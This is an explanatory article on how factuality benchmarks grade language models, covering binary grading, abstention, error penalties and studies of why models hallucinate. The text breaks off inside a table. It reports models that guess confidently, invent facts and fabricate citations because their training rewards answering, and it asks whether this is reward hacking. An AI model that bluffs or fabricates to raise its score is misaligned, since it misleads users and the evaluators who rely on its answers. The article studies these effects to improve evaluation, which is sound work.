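# Scoring factual answers so that reasonable mistakes and honest "I don't know" replies are treated fairly

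## What makes a wrong answer reasonable, and can a grader tell?

A factuality test measures how often a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, answers factual questions correctly. Each question has a gold answer, the reference answer that the test's makers take to be correct. A grader marks the model's reply by comparing it with the gold answer. The grader may be a person or a short program, and in many current tests it is another language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A careful mistake, a made-up name and an honest "I don't know" therefore all score zero. Researchers have proposed several scoring rules that treat these replies differently, but every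 such rule must deal with the problem that a well-founded mistake and an invention can look alike on the page.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from the AI company OpenAI, is a typical test. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the gold answer is Michio Sugeno. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test was built. One annotator wrote each question and answer, with a link to a supporting web page. Another annotator answered the question independently, and it stayed in only if the two answers matched. Each question also had to have a single answer that would not change over time. A third annotator worked through 1,000 of the questions, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the items were still faulty. A ChatGPT model receives the question, the gold answer and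 the reply, and grades the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. The grader in *Cortex*, a paper from October 2026, still uses the same three inputs and the same three grades.

A model abstains when it declines to answer a question, and its coverage is the share of questions it answers. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on two OpenAI models with very different coverage. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%, for a coverage of 36.8%. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, for a coverage of 97.4%. Binary grading ranks o4-mini higher, and results like this one lead people to suspect that such grading encourages guessing.

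A hallucination is a plausible false statement given as fact, which is close to how Kalai and colleagues define it. Wei and colleagues use the word more broadly, for both false outputs and answers "not substantiated by evidence". A true answer that the model had no grounds for is a hallucination only in this broader sense.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Researchers can ask for it as a percentage, or put the same question to the model many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. When they asked each question 100 times, the more frequent answers were more often right.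 A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gave only wrong answers, and stated 0% confidence in each, would have a calibration error of zero.

### Truth and support

The evidence available to an answerer can support giving a false answer or fail to support giving a true one.

| | The evidence supported the answer | The evidence did not support the answer |
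|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | Well-founded correct answer | Lucky guess |
| **The answer is false** | Justified error | Unjustified error |

Justified errors are easy to find. Wei and colleagues noticed that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. At least one of the dates is false, and a model that repeats it is following a reputable source. Other errors are unjustified. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could have supported any of them. A model can also be right by luck. If it has no information about someone's birthday and guesses a day, it will be right about once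 in 365 tries.

Philosophers have kept these questions apart for a long time. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) takes as a starting point that a person can be justified in believing something false. (Gettier's main argument is that a justified and true belief can still fall short of knowledge. Someone who takes the right date from a misprint in a reliable almanac has good grounds and a true belief, and got there by accident. So even the well-founded correct answers may include some luck.)

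Derek Parfit made a similar distinction about actions in his book *On What Matters* (2011). The Philosophers' Magazine article *not knowing everything that matters* explains his definitions. In the fact-relative sense, people ought to do what they have most reason to do given all the facts. In the evidence-relative sense, they ought to do what would be right if the beliefs that the available evidence supports were true. In the belief-relative sense, what they ought to do depends on what they believe, whether or not those beliefs are well-founded.

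*Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarises six of Parfit's examples about a doctor. In one, the doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient and justifiably believes that it will, but the patient dies. The treatment was wrong in the fact-relative sense but right in the evidence-relative sense, like a justified error in a factual answer. In another, which corresponds to a lucky guess, the doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to kill the patient, believes without justification that it will save the patient, and it does. A grader with a gold answer checks only whether an answer is right in the fact-relative sense.

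*"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) opens with a doctor who has to choose a treatment promptly because the patient will otherwise die. A language model, unlike this doctor, can nearly always decline to answer. Its evidence therefore has to favour one answer over the others and be strong enough to make answering better than saying "I don't know".

Whether a wrong answer is reasonable also depends on whose evidence counts. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes the evidence available in general from the evidence available to a particular person. For a language model the gap can be large, since a fact may be widely available on the web but absent from the training data. Not knowing that fact is a good excuse for a wrong answer unless the model has a search tool.

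### One question and six replies

In an invented case, a port authority changes its chair on 1 June 2026. On 1 September 2026, someone asks a model whose training data end in March 2026 who chairs the authority. The gold answer is the new chair's name. The model might give any of these six replies.

| Reply | True on 1 September? | Did the model's evidence support it? | Points under binary grading |
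|---|---|---|---|
| The old name, stated flatly | No | Largely | 0 |
| The old name "as of March 2026" | True of March; no claim about September | Yes | 0 |
| The old name, with a citation to an outdated page | No | Depends on the page | 0 |
| The new name, by a lucky guess | Yes | No | 1 |
| "I don't know" | No claim | No claim to support | 0 |
| An invented name | No | No | 0 |

Suppose a model picks a name at random from the authority's board and happens to name the new chair. It gets the only point, while a model that correctly reported who held the post in March and gave the date gets none.

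The first row includes "largely" because the training data gave the model excellent evidence about March but somewhat weaker evidence about September. If chairs of this authority serve five years on average, and are as likely to leave in one month as in any other, the chance that the post changed hands in the five months between is about 8%, so the old name had roughly a 92% chance of being right. Those are good odds, but a model that knows today's date could have recognized the uncertainty, and the flat reply gives the reader no hint of it. The strength of the citation also depends on the page, since an official page that the authority forgot to update is respectable evidence, while a page with a 2019 date at the top is weak evidence about 2026.

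SimpleQA's three grades would separate "I don't know" from wrong answers by counting it as not attempted. They would help less with a reply that gives the old name "as of March 2026". Wei and colleagues' instructions to the grader include an example reply that names the wrong child of Barack Obama and adds that the information could change over time, and they grade it as incorrect. But a grader could instead choose "not attempted" for the old name, because a statement about March does not contradict a gold answer about September. SimpleQA mostly avoids the problem because it leaves out questions whose answers change.

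### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed judging directly whether a statement was justified. They define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false", where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgement depends on what information the system had, how well AI of the time can understand the topic, and how strict the standards of evidence are in that field, but not on why the system made the statement. They think a penalty would be unfair if all the information pointed towards the statement being true.

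They also considered an honesty standard, under which a system may assert only what it believes. This is close to Parfit's belief-relative sense. They decided not to rely on it alone, partly because it is unclear what an AI system believes, and partly because training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood might produce a system that believes the falsehood.

A grader who applies the negligence standard must decide two things. The first is whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, given everything known at the time of grading, including facts that came out after the reply. The second is whether an AI system could have recognised this when it made the statement, given the information it had or could easily have obtained. If the developer should have supplied missing information, the developer may be to blame for the mistake.

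Evans and colleagues suggest judging what was feasible by comparing a system with other AI systems in as similar a situation as possible. If the standard were the system's own abilities, companies could escape blame by deploying weak systems. In their example, a system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. The claim was negligent if almost all other systems in that line of business would say something more truthful or admit that they do not know. They acknowledge that this comparison has weaknesses, since some niches have only one kind of system, and in others all the systems have the same incentive to make the same false claim. As an alternative, evaluators could score each statement for accuracy and train benchmark AI systems to predict those scores. A statement would then be negligent if both the evaluators and the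 benchmark systems scored it below some threshold.

On the port authority question, the invented name clearly fails this standard. The old name with its date passes, and the old name with a citation passes if there was good reason to rely on the page. The flat reply is harder to judge. It passes if most systems with training data up to March 2026 would say the same, but it starts to look negligent once most of them add the date. The same reply could therefore pass one year and fail a few years later. Evans and colleagues want this because they think standards should rise as AI improves.

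The lucky guess also passes, because evaluators with all the information find that the new name is true and never consider negligence. So the standard protects justified errors but doesn't prevent lucky guesses from getting credit.

It would also take a lot of work to apply to thousands of replies. Evans and colleagues suggest using quick automatic checks to predict the result of a full investigation, and fully investigating only the doubtful cases. But even a quick check requires some information about the evidence the system had.

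### What the grader sees

The usual grader has no information about how a model arrived at its answer. Suppose one model learned of the new chair from a news report, another guessed, and both wrote the same name. The SimpleQA grader receives the same question, gold answer and reply in both cases, so it has no basis for grading them differently. The same is true if one model took a wrong name from a respectable source and another made it up.

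Some graders are instructed to ignore even the few clues a reply contains. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has the grader ignore "any explanation or linguistic cues" and count random guesses as attempts. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure correctness separately from confidence, but the grade then carries no information about justification.

A grader can't rely on the model's stated reasons, because a model that can make up a name can also make up grounds for it. Models also don't ordinarily keep a record of which passages in their training data lie behind a given answer. Asking the same question many times is more promising, since a model that is guessing will often give different answers. But a consistent answer can still be poorly supported, because a model that has picked up a misconception may repeat it every time. Evans and colleagues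 mention that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

Graders also make mistakes about correctness, which is easier to judge than reasonableness. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, gives examples of replies whose grades are disputed: replies that correct an assumption in the question, replies with numbers that are only approximately right, and replies where it is unclear whether the model attempted an answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) traces some failures of language-model graders to the grader's own knowledge. In the port authority case, a grader whose training data also ended in March might mark the old name correct regardless of the gold answer.

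For these reasons most scoring designs do not try to grade justification itself. They use something easier to observe in its place:

- Stated confidence: the model gives a probability with its answer, and a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, turns it into points.
- Abstention: "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer, usually because of an error penalty, so a model with weak evidence does better to decline.
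- Date: the gold answer holds for a stated day, so the grader can check a reply about March against the facts in March.
- Source: the grader checks whether an identified source, such as a page that the reply cites, supports the statement, a property that researchers call attribution.

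## Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

Binary grading ignores all four of these signals. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that this does more than throw away information, because it gives developers a reason to build models that guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. They posted the paper in September 2025, and Nature published a revised version in April 2026. They compare language models to students in an exam, who get more marks by guessing than by leaving a blank. The argument runs as follows:

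1. The most influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, use binary grading.
2. Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best reply.
3. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores.
4. So models keep guessing confidently, even though researchers know several ways to make them guess less.

Anyone can check the claim about benchmarks by reading their grading rules, and the claim about abstaining can be proved with simple math. The claim about developers is much harder to check because it concerns what companies do.

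### Why abstaining never wins

The Nature paper calls the theorem Observation 1. Take a question with a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which would earn the point, plus some ways of saying "I don't know". The model doesn't know which answers would earn the point, but it has some beliefs, perhaps very vague ones, about how likely each answer is to be correct. The proof then takes five steps:

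- An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected score of p, because it earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
- An abstention has an expected score of 0, whatever the model believes.
- At least one answer on the list is correct, so the probabilities of all the answers add up to at least 1.
- If there are n answers, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/n or more. Otherwise the total would be less than 1.
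- Since 1/n is greater than 0, that answer has a higher expected score than any abstention.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. With a 1 in 365 chance each time, a model that guessed 1,000 birthdays would earn about three points on average and state about 997 false birthdays, while a model that said "I don't know" every time would earn nothing.

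The proof needs no assumptions about how the model works. Kalai and colleagues point out that it therefore covers models that can search the web, since binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. They also argue that the problem will not disappear as models learn more. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find, and that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answers. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori.

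The theorem assumes, however, that the model optimizes only for its score and, as the preprint states explicitly, that it has the information that grading is binary. At least one answer must also be able to earn the point. If a question has no correct answer and the grader rejects every attempt, a guess and an abstention both score zero.

The theorem also doesn't show how much a guess is worth. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that a random guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a multiple-choice question with four options. On open-ended tests, such as the programming problems in HumanEval or the school mathematics in GSM8K, only an informed guess is likely to earn points. A random string of code will essentially never pass a programming test. The incentive to guess blindly is therefore strong on multiple-choice tests and close to nil on some others, but an uncertain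 model's guesses are usually at least partly informed, so guessing can still raise its score.

### If every model guesses

If every model answers every question, binary grading ranks the models sensibly by how much they know. On a test with four options, a model that knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores about K + (1 − K)/4. A model that knows 60% of the answers scores about 70%, and one that knows 50% scores about 62.5%. Guessing adds some noise, but a model that knows more still has a higher expected score.

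The ranking goes wrong when only some of the models guess. A model that knows 60% of the answers and abstains on the rest scores 60%, which puts it behind the guesser that knows only 50%.

Kalai and colleagues accept measuring accuracy as long as the question includes an instruction to guess. When they gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that instruction, GPT-5-mini, which normally abstains far more often, scored slightly higher. They object that models answer ordinary users' questions as if they were taking an exam.

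Even a fair ranking by knowledge leaves out whether a model can tell which of its answers are shaky, which users need. If two models know the same facts and both always guess, they get the same score, even if only one can recognise its shaky answers. Someone who asks how many people an elevator can safely carry would be much better off with that model, provided it says when an answer is shaky.

### Ten benchmarks

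In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards (public rankings of models) to see how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities combines five benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard combines six, with three appearing in both. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each have their own leaderboard, bringing the total to ten different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Leaderboard | What the model has to do | Credit for "I don't know" |
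|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | None |
| MMLU-Pro | HELM and Open LLM | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Write text that follows exact instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Solve olympiad mathematics problems | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Reply to real users' messages | Partial |
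| BBH | Open LLM | Complete 23 kinds of difficult task | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Open LLM | Solve competition mathematics problems | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Reason in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | Fix problems in real software | None |
| HLE | Its own | Answer 2,500 expert-level questions | None |

WildBench is the only exception, and only a slight one. A language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to give a 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. A grader that follows these instructions could easily give an honest "I don't know" fewer points than a reply with an invented fact. Three of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders. Such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, which makes bluffing slightly more attractive.

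This is a small sample, and the authors chose the leaderboards themselves. But they checked that Google and OpenAI report results on many of the same tests, and Ravikumar found no credit for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K). So the claim that binary grading dominates looks right for 2025. HELM does contain some tests that reward admitting ignorance. In one, a test of social bias, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that one can't tell. But that test is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not the capabilities leaderboard that HELM puts first.

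The count of nine out of ten is less informative about factual hallucination than it may appear, because most of these benchmarks don't mainly test facts. In one IFEval task, the model must summarize a Wikipedia page without using any commas. A model that replies "I don't know" is failing to do the work rather than being honest about a gap in its knowledge. Similarly, a software fix that doesn't work is a failure but not exactly a false statement. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE are the main benchmarks where a model directly chooses between inventing a fact and honestly abstaining. The others matter for factual questions only if a habit of always answering carries over from one kind of task to another.

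### One good test against many

Several benchmarks already penalise hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think that adding more won't be enough. They imagine Model A, which signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and Model B, which is similar but always guesses when unsure. B will score higher than A on every test with binary grading.

For example, suppose both models are unsure about 20% of the questions on each test, and a quarter of B's guesses are right. B then leads by 5 points on every accuracy test. If a leaderboard averages ten accuracy tests and one hallucination test, A has to beat B by more than 50 points on the hallucination test to rank higher.

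They contrast this with chatbots' habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A single test could end that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests, whereas abstaining loses points on nearly all of them. They also cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which reported that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

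The argument is weaker if people look at more than the average. A law firm buying a research assistant can check the hallucination score separately, which gives developers who want law firms as customers a reason to improve that score. More such scores are also available now. Ravikumar describes an index that deducts a point for each wrong answer, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a leaderboard that reports how often models hedge. Kalai and his co-authors want to change how the older benchmarks are scored. Neither of these does that, but both make guessing easier to spot when a model has a good accuracy score.

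### Facts seen only once

Kalai and his co-authors also argue that false answers start in pretraining, the stage in which developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is post-training. Their proof shows that pretraining pushes a model towards making false statements even if the text contains no errors. A model that has read enough text learns to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so even someone who has memorised a million of them can't work out the next one.

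For facts like these, the paper gives a lower bound on the model's hallucination rate after pretraining. The rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data (the "singleton rate"). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The singleton rate matters because it indicates how much is missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. The proof does not depend on the model forgetting what it reads only once. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes an ideal learner that remembers every birthday it has seen. This learner still hallucinates at almost exactly the singleton rate, because it has learned how often people state a birthday instead of admitting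 ignorance, and it can only pick a random date for the birthdays it has not seen.

The bound applies only if the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs. This is different from whether its stated confidence is calibrated. Post-training can change those probabilities, so the authors do not think hallucination is inevitable. For example, a program that looks up answers in a database and says "I don't know" when it finds none would never hallucinate.

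The bound also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. According to the paper, this does not contradict a lower bound, and neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which PNAS published in February 2026. They began with bigram models, very simple language models that choose each item based only on the previous one. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination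 rate could stay below the singleton rate without breaking the bound because the models also became less well calibrated.

They then trained four small neural language models on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately making the models' calibration worse. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The model's accuracy at recalling facts on request stayed the same, whereas ordinary training would have slowly improved it.

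These results support the direction of the effect, but not a precise formula. Miao and Kearns found that its size varied a lot between models and datasets, and their models were tiny by current standards. The check is also not fully independent, because the paper thanks Kalai and Vempala for discussions and lists as its reviewers A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which match their initials and employers.

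None of this is relevant to whether grading rewards guessing. If every benchmark changed its rules, pretrained models would still make up birthdays, but developers would have more to gain from training them to stop.

### Choosing models by score

The Nature paper supports the claim about developers mostly with indirect evidence. Kalai and colleagues write that scores "are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of data and algorithms, and they point to the benchmark results that companies publish with new models. They also tested caution by making four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right. GPT-5's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49% to 42%.

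A developer who cared about the headline number would have a reason to reject this technique, but the experiment doesn't show that any developer has rejected one for that reason. At least one case points the other way, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly lower than that of the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini may have done better on other tests, but companies can evidently accept a lower accuracy score on some.

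OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and says that hallucinations persist "partly" because evaluations set the wrong incentives. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". So the claim that leaderboards make developers choose models that guess is an inference from the incentives. It is plausible because companies advertise their scores prominently, but outsiders can't easily see which models those companies decided not to release.

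Ravikumar separates three things that discussions of this argument often conflate: the reward a model gets during training, the use of benchmark scores to choose between finished models, and a company's product decisions. Changing the benchmarks would mainly affect the choice between finished models. It would affect training only where developers also train on the benchmark, as some do with GSM8K. He therefore considers benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient.

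### Rules that the model never sees

Observation 1 assumes that the grading rule is available to the model, but an ordinary benchmark question does not include one. The argument depends less on this assumption than it seems to, because model selection and training can also favor guessing. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, it will tend to be a version that guesses, even if none of them had any information about the rule. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more directly. A program scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent.

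There is good experimental evidence for the effect of training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They also invited the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, but that reply always earned 0 because every problem had an answer.

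After this training, all four models admitted ignorance much less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of word problems with no solution before training, but to only 8% afterwards. The models also declined fewer factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. A habit learned in mathematics can therefore carry over to factual questions, which makes the nine binary benchmarks more relevant than their subjects suggest. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the point for "I don't know" on those, three of the four models learned to decline most unanswerable questions.

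A guess at an unanswerable question earns nothing even under binary grading, yet the models in this experiment still answered such questions. They had therefore picked up a general habit of answering instead of working out the best reply to each question, which is what the test-taker in Observation 1 does.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar pattern in models that other groups had trained. They collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for instance because they rest on a false assumption or leave out essential information. They then tested versions of Tülu 3 that its makers had released after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made the model less likely to abstain when it should. In a separate comparison, two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were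 on average 24% worse at abstaining than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

The researchers suspect that rewards for correct answers are responsible, but their comparison can't show whether this is true because the training stages differ in data as well as rewards. Together with the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the comparison is still reasonably strong evidence that rewarding only correct answers during training discourages abstention. The evidence that leaderboards also discourage it, by influencing which models companies release, is considerably weaker.

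### Other reasons to sound sure

Overconfidence may also come from training on human preferences, in which developers ask people which of two replies they prefer and reward the model for producing replies like the preferred one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their choices learn to favor such answers too. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made models' language more overconfident. If this training is the main cause, models could remain overconfident even after every benchmark had changed its scoring rules.

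The Tülu 3 results complicate this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved while the model was learning from example replies and then from preferences. The main exception was questions with missing information, where it got worse. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect probably depends on what the raters see and what they are asked to judge, since a rater who doesn't check the facts may well reward an invention that a rater who does would punish.

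Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate incentive from ability more directly. He objects that the 2025 paper names both a model's lack of knowledge and its reward for answering as causes of hallucination, but does not separate them in an experiment. He registered his predictions in advance, then put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training and checked whether the works they cited exist.

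The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for sources made post-trained models invent many more citations, but it did not have this effect on pretrained models. These figures don't show that models had learned to deceive a careless grader. In one set of comparisons, pretrained models averaged only 0.09 citations per reply, against 1.31 for post-trained models, so they had far fewer chances to invent one. As Naboulsi acknowledges, the post-trained models may simply have been following the instruction to provide sources.

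His more specific prediction failed. Some of his questions had real but obscure sources and others had no possible source, and a model usually cannot supply a genuine citation for either. He reasoned that if lack of knowledge were the whole explanation, models should behave much the same on both kinds of question. If training also rewarded fabrication, post-training should raise the fabrication rate more where the incentive to fabricate was stronger. He found no such difference, even after adding three more models. This is some evidence against his version of the incentive account but little against the broader one, since a model that had learned always to supply a source might do so equally often for both kinds of question. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", and says proof would require changing the reward during training.

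*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, also lists the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that randomly assign different reward rules and then measure, on the same questions, how often the models hallucinate, how many questions they usefully answer, and how often they abstain unnecessarily. Such experiments could settle what effect rewards have in training. To test the claim about leaderboards, some prominent leaderboards would have to change their grading, and researchers would then check whether models released afterwards guess less.

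## How much should a wrong answer cost?

The usual proposal for discouraging guesses is to deduct points for wrong answers. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Binary grading is the special case L = 0. L determines how sure a model has to be before an answer is worth the risk, and can change which of two models ranks higher.

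### The break-even probability

Suppose that a model's best answer has a probability p of being correct. The model gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining always scores 0. Answering is better when the expression above is greater than 0, which means

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so someone who wants answers only when the model is at least 95% sure should set L to 19.

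| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score if p is 60% | Expected score if p is 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | 0.20 |

The old chair's name in the port authority example had about a 92% chance of still being right, so giving it was a good bet at every penalty in the table. But it was wrong, and at L = 4 the model loses 4 points for it, the same as for an invented name. Because an error penalty treats justified errors and invented answers alike, it is fair to careful models only over many questions. At L = 4, a model that makes 100 bets as good as this one will be right about 92 times and finish with about 60 points, while a model that makes up 100 names will lose nearly 400.

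Rewarding abstentions has the same effect as penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns t, so a model should answer when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts these to penalty scores, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t), which is −L, for a wrong answer. Because the same conversion applies to every reply, the two schemes also rank models in the same order. Kalai and colleagues preferred the reward in their experiments because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure.

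### Exams and Chow's rule

Examiners have long used negative marking. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college admission test, deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with five options, so a blind guess was worth 1/5 − (1/4 × 4/5) = 0 on average. With k options, a penalty of 1/(k − 1) cancels the gain from blind guessing.

The standard objection to negative marking is that it hurts cautious candidates. Suppose two candidates know the same things, and on 20 questions each can rule out two of the five options. If a wrong answer loses 1/4 of a point, a guess among the other three gains 1/3 − (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/6 of a point on average. A candidate who guesses on all 20 gains about 3.3 points on average, while one who leaves them blank gains nothing. Their scores differ because one was more willing to guess, although the examiner wanted to measure knowledge.

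This objection is weaker for language models. A model's willingness to answer is worth measuring because it affects everyone who uses the model and the developer can change it. But the score still combines knowledge with willingness to answer, so a low score could mean that a model knows little, guesses too much or abstains too much. Exam candidates also normally know the marking scheme, while most benchmarks don't include it in the instructions to the model. Kalai and colleagues want to change that.

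The SAT's penalty was also much smaller than the ones people now propose for language models, because it only had to ensure that blind guesses gained nothing on average. For a birthday, with 365 possible answers, a penalty of L = 1/364 would be enough. A model that was 5% confident in a date would still gain on average by stating it. Penalties of 1 or more also account for the harm that a false answer can cause.

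C. K. Chow worked out how to do this for pattern recognition, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads printed characters can classify an image or reject it, for example by passing it to a person. Chow assigned a cost to each outcome: C(correct), C(reject) and C(error). The machine should classify the image only if the probability of the likeliest character is at least

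1 − [C(reject) − C(correct)] / [C(error) − C(correct)].

A gain of 1 point is a cost of −1, so the costs here are −1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and L for an error. The formula then gives 1 − 1/(1 + L), which is L/(1 + L) again.

Chow's rule assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. An overconfident model will follow the rule and still lose points. If it assigns an answer a 90% chance of being right, its expected score at L = 4 is 0.5 points. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, it loses one point per answer on average.

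### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

The two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA show how small a penalty can reverse a ranking. Subtracting L times the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones gives these scores per 100 questions:

- GPT-5-mini: 16.0 − 20.8L
- o4-mini: 20.6 − 76.8L

These are equal when 4.6 = 56.0L, or L ≈ 0.08. Above that, GPT-5-mini is ahead.

| Error penalty (L) | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
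|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | −17.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −67.2 | −286.6 | 0 |

The tipping point is so low because o4-mini's extra answers were nearly all wrong. Per 100 questions, it answered about 61 more than GPT-5-mini but got only 4.6 more right, a success rate of roughly 7.6%. That rate is also the confidence threshold at the tipping point. The 4.6-point lead comes more from willingness to answer than from knowledge, since GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead (21.8% against 20.2%) when both models were told to guess.

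Both models score below zero in the last column. GPT-5-mini's score turns negative once L exceeds 16.0/20.8, or about 0.77, and o4-mini's once L exceeds about 0.27. A model scores higher than it would by always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. GPT-5-mini was right on 43.5% of the questions it answered, so its score is negative at any threshold above that. This doesn't mean it would do more harm than good in ordinary conversation, because SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard for models. GPT-5-mini also wasn't told about a penalty, and it might have scored above zero at L = 1 if it had given only the answers it was most confident in.

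Larger models are affected too. Kalai and colleagues scored four leading models at L = 1, again without telling them. They tested each model both normally and with the check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The figures are points per 100 questions.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 0, with check | L = 1 | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
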